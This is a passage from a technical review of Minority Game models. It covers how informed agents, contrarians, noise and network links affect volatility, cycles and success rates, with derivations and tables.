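The odd and even volatilities coincide above p*, which shows that the old alternation has gone but not what replaced it. Caridi and Ceva answered this with the entropy rate, the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next item in a sequence for someone who knows the items just before it. They cut the record of winning sides into overlapping words of length L. The record AABBA, for example, contains the three-letter words AAB, ABB and BBA. The entropy rate is then

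H_T = − Σ λ_i P_ij log₂ P_ij,

where λ_i is the share of the time that word i is the current one, P_ij is the probability that word j comes next, and the sum runs over all pairs of words. This quantity is unrelated to the predictability H, despite the similar symbol.

In a random sequence, the word AA leads to AA or AB with probability ½ each. Each possibility contributes −½ log₂ ½ = ½, so the uncertainty after AA is one bit. The same holds after every other word, and since the shares λ_i add up to 1, the entropy rate is 1.

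In a cycle that repeats AABB, the word AA always leads to AB, AB to BB, BB to BA, and BA back to AA. Every transition that occurs has probability P_ij = 1, and log₂ 1 = 0, so the entropy rate is 0. A sequence in which one side wins nine times out of ten after every word has an intermediate entropy rate of 0.47.

The entropy rate depends on the word length. If an observer of the AABB cycle remembers only the last winner, A is followed by A half the time and by B half the time, so the entropy rate is 1. The regularity appears only when the words are long enough. Caridi and Ceva therefore tried every word length from 1 to 10, for memories of 2, 5 and 8.

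With 3,721 agents and m = 2, the entropy rate for words of length 1 or 2 stays close to 1 as p increases from zero, then drops to 0 near p = 0.5 for words of length 2 or more. The drop occurs at the same share of informed agents as the change in volatility. The results for m = 5 and m = 8 are similar, but the drop occurs at smaller p.

Below p*, words longer than m letters contain some information, as in the standard game. For example, if m = 2 and the last three winners were AAA, the current history is AA. The first two letters are the previous occurrence of AA, and A won after it. If that was an odd occurrence, B will win now, and if it was an even one, the result is random. The two cases are about equally likely, so B wins about three times out of four. A two-letter word contains only the current history, so it does not show which side won the last time that history occurred.

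### Cycles above the turning point

An entropy rate of zero means that a given history is always followed by the same winning side. Caridi and Ceva explain this for p = 1, where most agents see their neighbours heading for the side that won last time, so they all choose the other side and the same side wins again. Most agents lose, and they keep giving points to the strategies that predicted the winning side but don't follow them in the next round.

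If the same side always wins after a given history, that history determines the next one, which consists of the last m − 1 winners and the new one. At m = 2 there are four histories, so the game must return to an earlier history within four rounds and then repeat itself. There are six possible cycles.

| Length of cycle | Repeating sequence of winners |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, or B |
| 2 | AB |
| 3 | AAB, or ABB |
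| 4 | AABB |

Most of these cycles skip some histories altogether, whereas the game below p* keeps passing through all of them.

Between p* and 1, the game stays in one cycle for many rounds and then jumps to another. These jumps produce a small but noticeable amount of entropy, and they become rarer as p approaches 1.

Above p*, anyone who knows the last m winners and the current cycle can predict the next winner until the cycle changes. Caridi and Ceva's model is therefore not "informationally efficient" there, although they apply that label to the whole region of small z. Just above the turning point, a population can have low volatility and a highly predictable record, the reverse of the standard game at the same memory length.

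### Who wins in a cycle

Caridi and Ceva do not report separate winnings for informed and uninformed agents. Volatility cannot substitute for these figures because, as Acosta, Caridi and colleagues point out, it measures the population's total winnings and not how the agents divide them. In the standard game, inequality between agents is greatest where volatility is lowest.

We can infer some of the behaviour in the cyclic range from the rules. Suppose that m = 2, every agent holds two strategies, and the game has settled into the cycle in which A always wins, so the only history is AA. An uninformed agent wins every round if at least one of its strategies gives A after AA, since that strategy gains a point each time. Three quarters of the uninformed agents hold such a strategy.

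If 60% of the population is informed, then the uninformed agents on side A make up 30% of the population. Side A has to stay below 50% to remain the minority, so the informed agents on side A must make up less than 20% of the population. Fewer than a third of the informed agents therefore win, compared with three quarters of the uninformed.

Longer cycles give the uninformed agents a smaller advantage, because an agent's best strategy rarely fits every history in the cycle. In the four-round cycle, the better of two random strategies is still right about 64% of the time on average, so the informed agents must win less than half of their rounds. Agents with more information therefore seem to do worse than those without it for as long as a cycle lasts. This calculation assumes that the scores have had time to settle, and it does not apply below p*, where the record does not repeat.

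The paper also gives few numbers for the size of the effect. It plots the volatilities as curves on logarithmic scales, but the text does not give their values at the turning point or at p = 1, or how much the 32 runs differed. It does not give the number of strategies each agent held in the simulations either, although agents hold two in Caridi and Ceva's earlier calculation for the standard game.

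### Later work

In their 2004 paper, Caridi and Ceva announced further work on other types of interaction, but they later worked mainly on the standard game. In *The underlying complex network of the Minority Game* (2008), they studied connections that exist even when no agent sees another's intentions. They linked two agents if every strategy of one differed from every strategy of the other in fewer than half of its rows. Such agents tend to make the same moves.

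With short memories, these links were tightly clustered, so two agents linked to the same third agent were much more likely than chance to be linked to each other. With 1,001 agents and a memory of 11, the number of links per agent had the same distribution as in a network with links placed at random. The paper suggests that combining the two networks could help in games where some agents interact explicitly. The result of Acosta, Guala and Marenco gives a reason to try this, because it implies that the behaviour of linked neighbours depends on how similar their strategies are.

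A separate model varies how many others each agent can observe, rather than the number of informed agents. *Proposal of a Network-Based Minority Game Model with Observation and Modification Processes* (Nishimoto, Tanev and Shimohara, 2013) puts the agents on a social network and lets them observe others and modify their choices before moving. Agents accumulated less wealth when each could observe more others, and the number observed could also change how unequally they shared it.

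## Why a few informed agents help and many do harm

In a crowded round, too many agents choose the side that won the last time the same history occurred. An informed agent who sees its neighbours choosing that side goes to the other. A few such agents bring the split closer to even, but too many make the other side the crowded one. Efficiency is highest when the share of informed agents is just large enough to offset the original crowding.

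*Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Collective Dynamics in Competitive, Multi-Agent Populations and Networks* (Johnson and Hui, 2003) extends the theory of crowds and anticrowds to any population that competes for a limited resource. In the standard game with a short memory, the largest crowds have almost no anticrowd, and agents who oppose their neighbours provide the missing anticrowd.

### Where the two pulls cancel

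Caridi and Ceva explain in words what happens when very few agents are informed and when all of them are, but they give no formula for the turning point. The estimate below is this report's own approximation and assumes a very large population in which each agent's intention is independent of its neighbours'.

The old winning side is the side that won the last time the current history occurred. Let x be the share of agents who intend to join it. Uninformed agents do what they intend, so a share x of them end up on that side. Let g_k(x) be the probability that an informed agent ends up on that side, where k is the number of its four neighbours who are also informed.

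| Informed neighbours k | g_k(x) | Value at x = ¾ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 − x | 0.25 |
| 2 | (1 − x)² + 2x²(1 − x) | 0.34 |
| 3 | (1 − x)³ + 3x(1 − x)² | 0.16 |
| 4 | (1 − x)⁴ + 4x(1 − x)³ + 6x³(1 − x)² | 0.21 |

The row for k = 2 shows how the formulas arise. The agent joins the old winning side if both neighbours intend to join the other side, which has probability (1 − x)². It also joins the old winning side if the neighbours disagree, which has probability 2x(1 − x), and its own strategy points to that side, which has probability x.

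The number of informed neighbours follows the binomial distribution, so the share of the whole population on the old winning side is

(1 − p)x + p Σ C(4, k) p^k (1 − p)^(4−k) g_k(x),

where k runs from 0 to 4.

When p = 0.3, about 24% of the informed agents have no informed neighbour, 41% have one, 26% have two, 8% have three and 1% have four. If x = ¾, its maximum when each agent holds two strategies, weighting the values in the table by these percentages gives 39% of the informed agents on the old winning side. The share of the whole population on that side is then 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.39, or about 0.64.

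| Informed share p | Informed agents on the old winning side | All agents on the old winning side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 75% | The other side |
| 0.11 | 57% | 73% | The other side |
| 0.3 | 39% | 64% | The other side |
| 0.53 | 28% | 50% | Either |
| 0.75 | 22% | 35% | The old winner again |
| 1 | 21% | 21% | The old winner again |

The first few informed agents change little, because most of them have no informed neighbour to react to. At p = 0.3, the distance from an even split has fallen from 25 percentage points to 14. The part of volatility that comes from crowding depends on the square of that distance, so it has fallen to less than a third of its original value.

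The two groups' leans cancel when the informed fraction p is about 0.53. At that value, 75% of the uninformed agents choose the old winning side and 25% choose the other, a net lean of 0.5 per agent. The informed agents lean the other way by 72% to 28%, or 0.44 per agent. Weighted by group size, the leans are 0.47 × 0.5 and 0.53 × 0.44, both about 0.23. Chong and colleagues derive a threshold for language-model agents from the same kind of balance.

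In Caridi and Ceva's simulations with 3,721 agents and m = 2, period-two dynamics had disappeared by about p = 0.5. The estimate is therefore close, although it takes only the rules from the simulations.

At m = 2, x varies between 0.64 and 0.75, depending on how many histories have occurred an odd number of times. The balance hardly changes, from 0.531 when x is 0.75 to 0.533 when x is 0.64. A weaker crowd is easier to offset, but it also gives the informed agents a weaker signal, and the two effects nearly cancel.

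### Why the old winner wins again

Below the balance point, more than half of the population joins the side that won last time, so that side loses and the period-two dynamics continue. Above the balance point, less than half joins, so the side wins again. The strategies that recommended it gain a second point, the same number of agents intend to go there at the next occurrence, and the side wins a third time. In this approximation, Caridi and Ceva's argument for a fully informed population holds at every share above the balance point, and the game settles into short cycles.

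Lo and colleagues use a similar criterion for a version of the bar problem in which the capacity can differ from half the population. The outcomes alternate only as long as each crowd exceeds the capacity. With 101 agents and room for 90, a crowd of about 76 never fills the bar, so attendance stays within capacity permanently. In the informed-agent model, the capacity stays at half the population, and the crowd shrinks until it fits.

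The size of the margin may also explain why the game changes cycles less often as p approaches 1. At p = 0.6, the old winning side stays two to five percentage points below half, depending on x. With 3,721 agents, the random error in the split is about 0.8 points, so the other side occasionally wins by chance after a given history, which moves the game to a different cycle. When everyone is informed, the margin is at least 15 points, so this should almost never happen.

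A fully informed population does worse than the standard game mainly because it is crowded in every round. A split of 21% to 79% is only slightly more lopsided than one of 25% to 75%, but about half of the rounds in the standard game are close to coin tosses, and a cycle has no such rounds. With m = 2 and all agents informed, the approximation gives a success rate between 21% in the shortest cycles and 34% in the longest. The formula of Lo and colleagues gives about 41% for a large standard game with the same memory.

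Under the same approximation, informed agents do better below the turning point. In a crowded round at p = 0.3, roughly 61% of them win, compared with 25% of the uninformed. The uninformed do better in the cycles above the turning point, so informed agents lose their advantage at the same share at which being informed stops helping the population.

### Contrarians: opposition without information

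If the informed agents help by opposing the crowd, agents who oppose it for another reason should have the same effect. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues simulated such agents in *Effects of Contrarians in the Minority Game*. A contrarian sees only the public record, like everyone else, and does the opposite of what its best strategy recommends. Its strategies earn virtual points in the usual way, so when a contrarian loses, the strategy it disobeyed has often just gained a point.

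The simulations used 101 agents with two strategies each, ran for 10,000 rounds, and were averaged over 50 runs. The success rate peaked at about 0.485 with m = 4 and 25% to 30% contrarians. That is about 49 winners a round out of a possible 50, compared with an average of between 46 and 47 for agents choosing at random. The memory length with the lowest volatility fell from m = 6 to m = 4, similar to the shift toward shorter memories that a few informed agents produce.

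The sizes of the crowds and anticrowds at m = 2 explain why so few contrarians have such a large effect. In the standard game, about 24 of 101 agents use the top strategy, and only one or two use its opposite. If a quarter of the population are contrarians, about six of the 24 make the opposite move, leaving 18 in the crowd. A contrarian share c multiplies every difference between a crowd and its anticrowd by 1 − 2c. At c = 0.25 these differences halve, so the crowding part of volatility, which depends on their squares, falls to a quarter.

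Zhong and colleagues derived the success rate for small and for large c separately. Suppose first that the contrarians are too few to change which side wins. The normal agents then succeed at the rate they would have in the standard game, R(0). Contrarians win exactly when their best strategy is wrong, so their rate is 1 − R(0). The average over the population is

R(c) = (1 − c)R(0) + c(1 − R(0)) = R(0) + c(1 − 2R(0)).

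R(0) is below one half, so each added contrarian raises the average. At m = 2, where R(0) is about 0.39 for 101 agents, 20% contrarians should raise the average to about 0.43.

When c is large, one side often wins in every round. Suppose that side is A. As in the informed-agent model's cycle in which A always wins, three quarters of all agents come to rely on a strategy that gives A. The normal agents among them go to A and win, while the contrarians go to B and lose. The remaining quarter of the population has only strategies that give B, so here the normal agents lose and the contrarians win. The winners are three quarters of the normal agents and one quarter of the contrarians:

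R(c) = ¾(1 − c) + ¼c = ¾ − c/2.

This pattern can last only if A stays in the minority, which requires ¾ − c/2 < ½, that is, c > ½.

Setting the two expressions equal gives

c(3/2 − 2R(0)) = ¾ − R(0),

and the right side is exactly half of the bracket on the left, so c = ½ whatever R(0) is. Both formulas give a success rate of one half at that point, which is the best a large population can do.

Contrarians win more often than normal agents only when there are few of them. With m = 2 and few contrarians, the contrarians won well over half of their rounds, and the normal agents did about as well as in the standard game. With many contrarians, the few normal agents won nearly 70% of the time and the contrarians about 25%. In these games with 101 agents, the two success rates were equal at a contrarian share of about 0.36. Zhong and colleagues found that the share with the highest average success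 moves towards one half as the population grows.

Contrarians therefore reproduce the improvement, the reversal and the repeating outcomes without any local information. Seeing the neighbours' intentions matters in Caridi and Ceva's model because it makes agents act against the crowd. An informed agent with a single informed neighbour has the same chance of joining the old winning side as a contrarian, 1 − x. The balance point is slightly higher for informed agents (0.53) than for contrarians (0.5) because some informed agents have no informed neighbours and follow the crowd.

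### Where the approximation fails

The approximation puts p* at about 0.53 for every memory length m, but in the simulations with 3,721 agents p* fell as m rose from 2 to 5 and 8. The contrarian model has a similar drift. With 101 agents, the two success rates cross at 0.36 when m = 2, and the peak at m = 4 is at 0.25 to 0.3. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the finite population. A longer memory allows many more strategies, so fewer agents use the same one, and the simple alternation assumed by the formula for small c breaks down at a lower share of contrarians. If the same is true of informed agents, p* at m = 8 should rise towards one half in much larger populations. Caridi and Ceva do not give results that would test this.

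In a finite population, chance can decide a nearly even split. The random error in the split is about 2.6 percentage points for 361 agents and 0.8 points for 3,721. With x = ¾, chance can decide the winner when p is within about 0.04 of the balance point in the smaller population and about 0.013 in the larger one. This fits the finding that the intermediate zone narrows as the population grows.

The intentions of linked agents are not independent. Acosta and colleagues found that at low levels of interaction, informed agents end up playing their most similar strategies. This correlation by itself hardly moves the balance. If all linked neighbours always had the same intention, g_k would be 1 − x for every k above zero, and the pulls would still cancel at about 0.53. However, neighbours who switch sides together would increase the random error.

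A more serious difficulty is that an informed agent who has settled on one strategy no longer follows the scores. It is as likely to intend to join the other side as the old winning side, and so is a neighbour who has settled in the same way. Such agents leave the crowd but do not oppose it. If all linked agents behaved like this, 69% of the population would join the old winning side at p = 0.3, instead of 64%, and the share would never fall below half. The old winner would always lose, and the game would not enter the cycles that the simulations found near p = 0.5. The improvement at small p may therefore come largely from agents leaving the crowd, but the reversal requires agents who oppose it.

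### Would any noise or variety do as well?

Anything that stops agents from moving together should reduce crowding, so a few informed agents could help simply because they add disorder. Several variants of the game allow a comparison with other sources of disorder.

The simplest is noise. In *Generalized strategies in the Minority Game* (Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, 2000), every agent plays the worse of its two strategies with probability θ, from 0 to ½. As θ rises, the standard deviation of attendance at first falls in proportion to 1 − 2θ, as the crowds lose members and the anticrowds gain them, and then levels off. With 101 agents and m = 2, it reached 4.5 at θ = ½ (a volatility of 0.20), compared with 5.0 for agents choosing at random (0.25).

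Jefferies, Hart and colleagues, in *Mixed population Minority Game with generalized strategies*, made only a share q of the agents noisy. Their formula for the standard deviation is

σ = (1 − 2qθ)σ₀,

where σ₀ is the value in the standard game. Even at θ = ½, the population stays above the coin-toss level unless q exceeds 1 − √N/(2σ₀). Taking the volatility of 1.9 that applies to 101 agents at m = 2, this threshold is about 64%. By the formula for small c, about 32% contrarians would be enough to reach the coin-toss success rate of 46%. A contrarian is worth two noisy agents because it leaves the crowd and also joins the other side. Noise of this kind also has no harmful excess, since making everybody noisy leaves the population slightly better than coin-tossers.

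Yip, Lo and colleagues, in *Enhanced Winning in a Competing Population by Random Participation*, studied agents who sit out some rounds. Each joins a round with a fixed probability, usually one half, and updates its strategies' scores only in the rounds it plays. When it plays, it uses its best strategy like any other agent. With short memories, a single such agent won significantly more often than the agents who played every round, whether its probability of joining was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. With longer memories, near the point where agents in the standard game coordinate best, it did worse than the others.

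Two controls help identify the cause. When the agent sat out at random but kept scoring its strategies in every round, it had no advantage. The advantage therefore comes from having scores that differ from everyone else's. In the other control, agents randomly chose whether to join and which side to take. They also avoided the crowd but won less often than agents who used their partial scores.

Avoiding the crowd only brings a randomly participating agent close to winning half its rounds, whereas a few contrarians can win about 60% of theirs. In about one run in sixteen at m = 2, the randomly participating agent happened to hold two identical strategies. Its success rate in those runs was ½ − ε, where ε measures how far the outcomes of the rounds it played favoured one side after each history. The rate is below ½ because when the other 100 agents split evenly, whichever side the agent joins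 becomes the majority, so it loses.

Yip and colleagues then raised the share of randomly participating agents in a population of 101 with m = 2. The success rates of these agents and of the regular agents stayed almost constant until the share reached about 60%. Above that, the randomly participating agents did worse and the regular agents did better. At the same population size and memory, contrarians lost their advantage when they made up 36% of the population. This difference in thresholds is what one would expect if the randomly participating agents were merely missing from the crowd. Only half of them play in a typical round, so the regular agents remain the majority of players until the share reaches two thirds.

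A turning point can have causes other than opposition. *Controlling herding in minority game systems* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) permanently pins some agents to one side or the other while the rest react to their neighbours' previous choices. On networks of 1,001 agents, the variance was lowest when about 40% were pinned. Pinned agents damp the swings, but if more of them are on one side than the other, they also push average attendance away from an even split. The variance is the sum of the two effects, and the second eventually outweighs the first. Because the harm here comes from a permanent bias, the repeating cycles above p* are better evidence of opposition than the existence of a best share.

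There can also be a best amount of local information when agents use it to imitate each other. *Theory of enhanced performance emerging in a sparsely-connected competitive population* analyses agents who copy whichever linked agent has the best-scoring strategy. With a few links, agents can copy others whose own strategies are nearly identical and who therefore rarely join the crowd. With many links, they copy strategies that have just scored well and are about to lose.

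The best case for variety among agents is in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, by Wong, Lim and Gao. They gave each agent a random initial preference between its two strategies and changed nothing else. Agents with the same strategies then switched between them at different times, so fewer of them moved together. Over a wide range, volatility was inversely proportional to diversity. It kept falling as diversity grew, and the population approached a Nash equilibrium. However, the population took longer to settle, and the agents' winnings varied more.

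Varied initial preferences alone can therefore provide at least part of the benefit of a few informed agents, without the risk of overshooting. Wong and colleagues conclude that the crowding in the standard game is largely an artefact of starting all strategies with equal scores. Caridi and Ceva start from the standard game, so their simulations do not show how much informed agents would add to a population that already starts with varied preferences.

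## Other kinds of local information: neighbours' past moves and neighbours' advice

The informed agents in Caridi and Ceva's model learn what their neighbours intend to do and then do the opposite. Other physicists use "local information" for different arrangements. In some games an agent sees what its neighbours did in the previous round. In others it hears a neighbour's forecast, or sees how much a neighbour has won, and may copy that neighbour. In a few games an agent only has to be in the minority of its own neighbourhood to win. Some of these arrangements reduce volatility far below that of the standard game, and others raise it well above the coin-toss level.

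### Neighbours' last moves instead of the public record

Kalinowski, Schulz and Briese (2000), in *Cooperation in the Minority Game with local information*, arranged the agents in a circle and removed the public record of past outcomes. An agent with m = 3 sees its own last move and those of its left and right neighbours, and looks up that string (ABB, for example) in its strategy tables as it would a history in the standard game. With m = 5 it sees two neighbours on each side. An agent still wins by being in the minority of the whole population, and its strategies score points by the same rule.

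When m was 1 or 2, σ grew in proportion to N, as it does in the crowded region of the standard game. At m = 1, an agent sees only its own last move. For m ≥ 3, σ grew in proportion to √N. Volatility was lowest at m = 3 for populations of 101, 501 and 1,001, whereas the best memory length in the standard game grows with the population.

On the circle, agents with the same table usually look up different rows, so a larger population does not produce a proportionally larger crowd.

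Two controls show that agents on the circle need inputs that overlap with their neighbours' and also record real moves. When every agent received its own random string, volatility at m = 3 rose almost to the coin-toss level. When each agent instead read its own stretch of one random string shared by the whole circle, so that neighbours' inputs still overlapped, volatility was between the levels of the real game and the fully random one. In the crowded standard game, by contrast, Cavagna found that a false public record works about as well as a true one. The difference makes sense if agents on the circle coordinate by reacting to one another, since a made-up string contains no reactions.

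Kalinowski and colleagues also let agents change their memory length and number of strategies. Each of the 101 agents started with m = 5 and four strategies. From time to time, an agent copied both values from a neighbour who had clearly scored more points, with occasional small mutations. After 450 rounds of copying, most agents had a memory of 2 or 3 and two or three strategies. When they instead replaced the worst agent in the population with a variant of the best one, nothing improved, perhaps because a memory length that suits one part of the circle need not suit another.

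### A local record beside the public one

In *Minority Game With Peer Pressure*, Chau, Chow and Ho added a local record to the public one. The agents sit on a ring, and each agent's local record lists the minority side among that agent and its two neighbours in recent rounds. A strategy gives a move for every combination of public and local history, and an agent still wins by being in the minority of the whole population. The lengths of the two records added up to five rounds, and the simulations averaged 1,000 runs for each setting.

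In crowded populations, volatility was far below that of the standard game for every mixture of the two records. Around the point where the standard game does best, volatility was higher than in that game, because agents there have to coordinate through two kinds of record at once, which is harder. When the two records were about equally long, volatility was close to the coin-toss level at all population sizes.

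Volatility in crowded populations was lowest in games with no public record, where many agents froze on one choice. Suppose two neighbouring agents have only strategies that give A after an unbroken run of B in the local record. Once both agents have that record, both choose A. Each agent's group of three then has at least two agents choosing A, so B is the local minority again. The record does not change, and both agents choose A for the rest of the game.

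Frozen agents do not switch sides, which removes much of the volatility. The variance may overstate how much they improve efficiency, though, because Chau and colleagues measured it around each run's average attendance. A permanent surplus of frozen agents on side A would leave the variance low while wasting places on side B.

Freezing also requires fixed neighbours. When the program gave each agent two new random partners every round, no agent froze, and volatility in the runs without a public record returned to the coin-toss level.

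### Winning within one's own neighbourhood

In the circle game and the ring game, agents use local information but compete with the whole population. *The Local Minority Game*, by Moelbert and De Los Rios, makes the competition local too. Each agent on a line tries to be in the minority among itself and its two nearest neighbours, and it remembers only the results of that group of three. In the standard game at most (N − 1)/2 agents can win a round, but in the local game everyone can win because the groups overlap. For example, if the sides alternate (ABABAB) along a ring with an even number of agents, every agent has two neighbours on the other side and wins.

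To find out whether the agents would reach such a pattern, Moelbert and De Los Rios gave each one two exactly opposite strategies. A parameter called temperature, T, sets how often an agent uses the lower-scoring strategy. When agents had short memories, they formed stretches in which each agent stuck to one strategy and kept winning. Where the patterns of two adjacent stretches did not line up, the agents at the border could not all win.

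On a square grid with four neighbours each and T = 1, the agents settled into such an order with memories of 2 and 3 rounds but kept switching between strategies with a memory of 4. An approximate calculation suggests that the temperature at which order breaks down halves with every extra round of memory.

The agents did much better when they knew what both of their strategies would have earned, including the effect of their own move. Even with a memory of 8 and a temperature of 1,000, 99.9% of them settled on one strategy. In a group of three or five, a single agent often decides the result, so ignoring its own effect is a larger mistake than in a population of hundreds. Randomly assigned strategies did worse than pairs of opposite strategies, because an agent may hold no strategy that fits the pattern around it.

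Moelbert and De Los Rios counted settled agents and local winners. These counts give little information about how the whole population splits, because an agent can be in the minority of its neighbourhood but in the majority overall. Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo measured the overall split in *The Evolutionary Minority Game with Local Coordination*, using a version of the game without strategy tables. Each agent has its own probability of choosing side A, gains a point when it wins and loses one when it loses. When its score falls below zero, it changes this probability slightly at random.

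If an agent wins by being in the minority of the whole population, such a population reaches a volatility of about 1/8, half the level that random choices produce. When an agent won by being in the minority of a small neighbourhood, volatility over the whole population fell to around 1/16, although no agent took the whole population into account. This held on rings, grids and random networks.

It failed for neighbourhoods of about half the population on rings and grids, where volatility rose above 1/8. Most agents in those games were securely in a local minority, so they kept collecting points and stopped adjusting, and the population stayed stuck in a poor split. Resetting all accounts to zero every 500 rounds let the population leave that split and brought volatility down again.

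Fagiolo and Valente (2005), in *Minority Games, Local Interactions, and Endogenous Networks*, dropped the strategies as well. Each of 100 agents sees the last moves of a fixed set of others and takes the side that fewer of them chose. On average, only a fifth of the agents may change sides in any round, which probably prevents the overshoot that occurs when everyone reacts at once. Agents with 5 links won more often than those with 25, who won more often than those with 55.

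When agents could replace links that had given poor guidance with random new ones, the population split into two nearly equal groups. Agents in each group mostly watched members of the other, and almost every agent won in almost every round. With 5 links, this happened only after Fagiolo and Valente made the agents quicker to drop a link.

### Following the contact with the best record

*Competition in Social Networks*, by Anghel, Toroczkai and colleagues, started the work on games in which agents copy their neighbours' advice. Its model keeps the minority game's public record, strategy tables and global winning rule, and adds a random network in which any two agents are linked with probability ℓ.

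1. Each agent looks up the public history in its best strategy. The result is its prediction of the winning side.
2. All agents tell their contacts their predictions at the same moment.
3. Each agent compares how often its contacts, and it itself, have predicted correctly since the start of the game. It moves as the best of them predicts.
4. The minority of the whole population wins, and the agents update all scores.

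An agent here learns about intentions in the current round, as in Caridi and Ceva's model, but it follows one trusted neighbour instead of opposing the majority. Clemson and Evans (2011) point out in *The Emergence of Leadership in Social Networks* that the advice travels only one link, because an agent passes on its own prediction even when it acts on someone else's.

With 101 agents and m = 2, volatility was lowest when each agent had 10 to 20 contacts on average. This range did not change with population size. Some of these runs had lower volatility than the standard game at its own best memory length, m = 6. The paper reports a variance of 1.07 for one networked run at ℓ = 0.1 and 2.36 for one standard run.

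These figures are almost certainly standard deviations. A variance of 2.36 would mean a σ of about 1.5, but Anghel and colleagues report that σ never fell below 2.0 in 500 deals of the strategies in the standard game. On that reading, the volatility is 0.011 for the networked run and 0.055 for the standard one, against 0.25 for agents who choose at random. The networked run therefore has about one more winner per round than the standard one.

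Anghel and colleagues found the best runs by searching: they either kept the strategies fixed and tried 50 random networks, or kept the network fixed and tried 50 assignments of strategies. They report that runs this good are easy to find within 50 samples when agents have the right number of contacts. This shows that some combinations of network and strategies coordinate almost perfectly, but not that a typical population with 10 contacts per agent will. With m = 8, links did not have this benefit, and dense networks made the population perform worse.

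Anghel and colleagues attribute the minimum in volatility to two competing crowds. The first, also present in the standard game, consists of agents who share a strategy. Agents with contacts can take advice from outside this crowd, which breaks it up. With too many contacts, however, many agents follow the one with the best record and form a second crowd. Volatility is lowest where neither crowd is large.

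Followers greatly outnumber leaders. With m = 6, over 90% of the agents had nobody following them, and the number of leaders with k followers fell roughly as 1/k. The same pattern appeared when agents made their predictions by tossing coins, so a large following in this game is not evidence of skill. Clemson and Evans found that a few leaders also emerged on scale-free networks, where some agents have very many links, and on rings, although the number of leaders fell less steeply with k on rings.

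### Why a few contacts help

The theory by Lo and colleagues for this game shows which agents' advice is worth having. With 101 agents, m = 1 and no links, about 25 agents hold two identical strategies, about 50 hold strategies that differ in one of the two rows, and about 25 hold exactly opposite strategies. Agents with identical strategies cannot follow the crowd, and they win half of their rounds. Those whose strategies differ in one row win 3/8, and those with opposite strategies, who can always join the crowd, win only 5/16.

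Over a long game, the best predictors are therefore the agents who never switch. At ℓ = 0.1, an agent has at least one of these 25 among its contacts with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. An agent who follows such a contact in effect uses a fixed table instead of chasing the latest winner.

More contacts undermine this, because an agent then knows several non-switchers whose long-run records are nearly equal. The one slightly ahead at any moment is the one that has just won, and its strategy table points to the side that is about to be crowded. Agents whose two strategies differ gain from the first few links and lose from later ones, while agents whose two strategies are identical lose from the first link on. Lo and colleagues' formulas closely matched the simulations at m = 1.

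In a slight variant of the rule, each agent follows the second-best of its contacts. This gave a higher success rate over a wide range of ℓ, and the best number of links was much larger. Agents that avoid the current leader among their contacts still seem to get most of the benefit of a good long-run adviser.

### When links make crowding worse

In other networked games, adding links only does harm. In *Dynamical interplay between local connectivity and global competition in a networked population*, Gourley, Choe and colleagues also used 101 agents, random links and global winning. In each round, each agent follows the strategy with the most virtual points among its own and its contacts'. With m = 1, the average success rate fell quickly as ℓ rose and levelled off near ℓ = 0.1, which is about where Anghel and colleagues found the lowest volatility at m = 2.

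In the crowded region, the strategy in front is simply the one that was right last time, and it is about to lose. Access to more strategies makes it easier to find that one. In the second theory by Lo and colleagues, an agent with k contacts behaves like an agent holding 2(k + 1) strategies. If only the current history has an odd count, the chance that it joins the old winning side is

1 − (½)^(2(k+1)).

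This is 3/4 for an agent without contacts, 15/16 with one contact and 63/64 with two. Isolated agents do best.

When everyone has a link to everyone, the attendance on one side cycles through N, N, N/2, N/2. Nobody wins in the first two of these four rounds, and about half the agents win in each of the other two, so the success rate is about one quarter. It is nearly the same for all agents. Adding links widened the gap between the best and worst agents up to about two links per agent, and adding more closed it.

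In *Minority game with local interactions due to the presence of herding behavior*, Cajueiro and De Camargo used the same rule on regular, random and small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long-range ones). On all three, volatility was much larger than in the standard game, and the dip in the curve moved to a higher z. They call the contact with the highest-scoring strategy the "most informed" one, but in a crowded population that contact's strategy is the most likely to fail next.

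| Game | Whom an agent follows | Effect with short memories |
|---|---|---|
| Anghel and colleagues | The contact who has predicted best since the start | Volatility lowest at 10 to 20 contacts |
| Lo and colleagues' variant | The second-best such contact | Higher success rate over a wide range of links |
| Gourley and colleagues | The contact holding the top-scoring strategy | Success rate falls as links increase |
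| Cajueiro and De Camargo | The contact holding the top-scoring strategy | Volatility far above the standard game |

The result depends on whether agents compare one another's records or their strategies' scores. An agent's record shows whether it tends to join the majority, while a strategy's score shows only what won recently.

Comparing records does not always help, however. In *Effects of substrate network topologies on competition dynamics*, Lee and Jeong let 1,001 agents on several types of network follow the contact who had won most often. For most networks and memory lengths, volatility was higher than in the standard game and even than the coin-toss level. The exception was a line on which each agent was linked to the two nearest agents on either side. With m = 2 it gave the lowest volatility of all the simulations, but with m = 3 it was already inefficient. On networks with a few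 very well-connected agents, those agents tended to score worse than the others, because their followers joined them on the same side and made it the majority.

The harmful rule can do good in the bar problem when the capacity L is above 3N/4, so that a population without links never fills the bar. Gourley and colleagues found that the quarter of agents whose strategies both recommend staying at home then lose every time. Linking them to others raises the success rate to

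3/4 + 1/4 × [1 − (1 − ℓ)^(3N/4)].

This lasts until the bar is full. With 101 agents and 90 places, the bar fills at ℓ of about 0.011, or about one link per agent, where the success rate is 89%. At higher ℓ, the newcomers overfill the bar and the advantage disappears.

Errors can make the rule work even in the ordinary game. In *Error-driven Global Transition in a Competitive Population on a Network*, Choe, Johnson and Hui reversed the advice that an agent receives through its links with probability q. An agent with reversed advice acts as a contrarian, doing the opposite of what the top strategy recommends. As q rose, the fluctuations fell to a minimum at a critical error rate and then grew again. If everyone is linked to everyone, a share q should oppose the top strategy and the rest should follow it, so the two groups should balance at q = ½. In simulations of well-connected populations,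 the critical rate was near that value. Above the critical rate, the winning side either stayed the same in every round or alternated strictly.

Agents can also copy another agent's way of choosing instead of its move in the current round. *Evolutionary Minority Games: The Benefits of Imitation* applies this to the evolutionary game and shows that it brings the population close to the best split, as long as each copy includes a small random change.

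### Slanina's imitators

In most of these games, every agent receives the same kind of local information. Slanina's *Social organization in the Minority Game model* lets only a subset of agents use it, which makes his model the closest to Caridi and Ceva's among the copying games. He placed 1,001 agents on a line, gave each two strategies, and randomly labelled a share p of them as potential imitators. The others, whom he calls leaders, always use their own best strategy.

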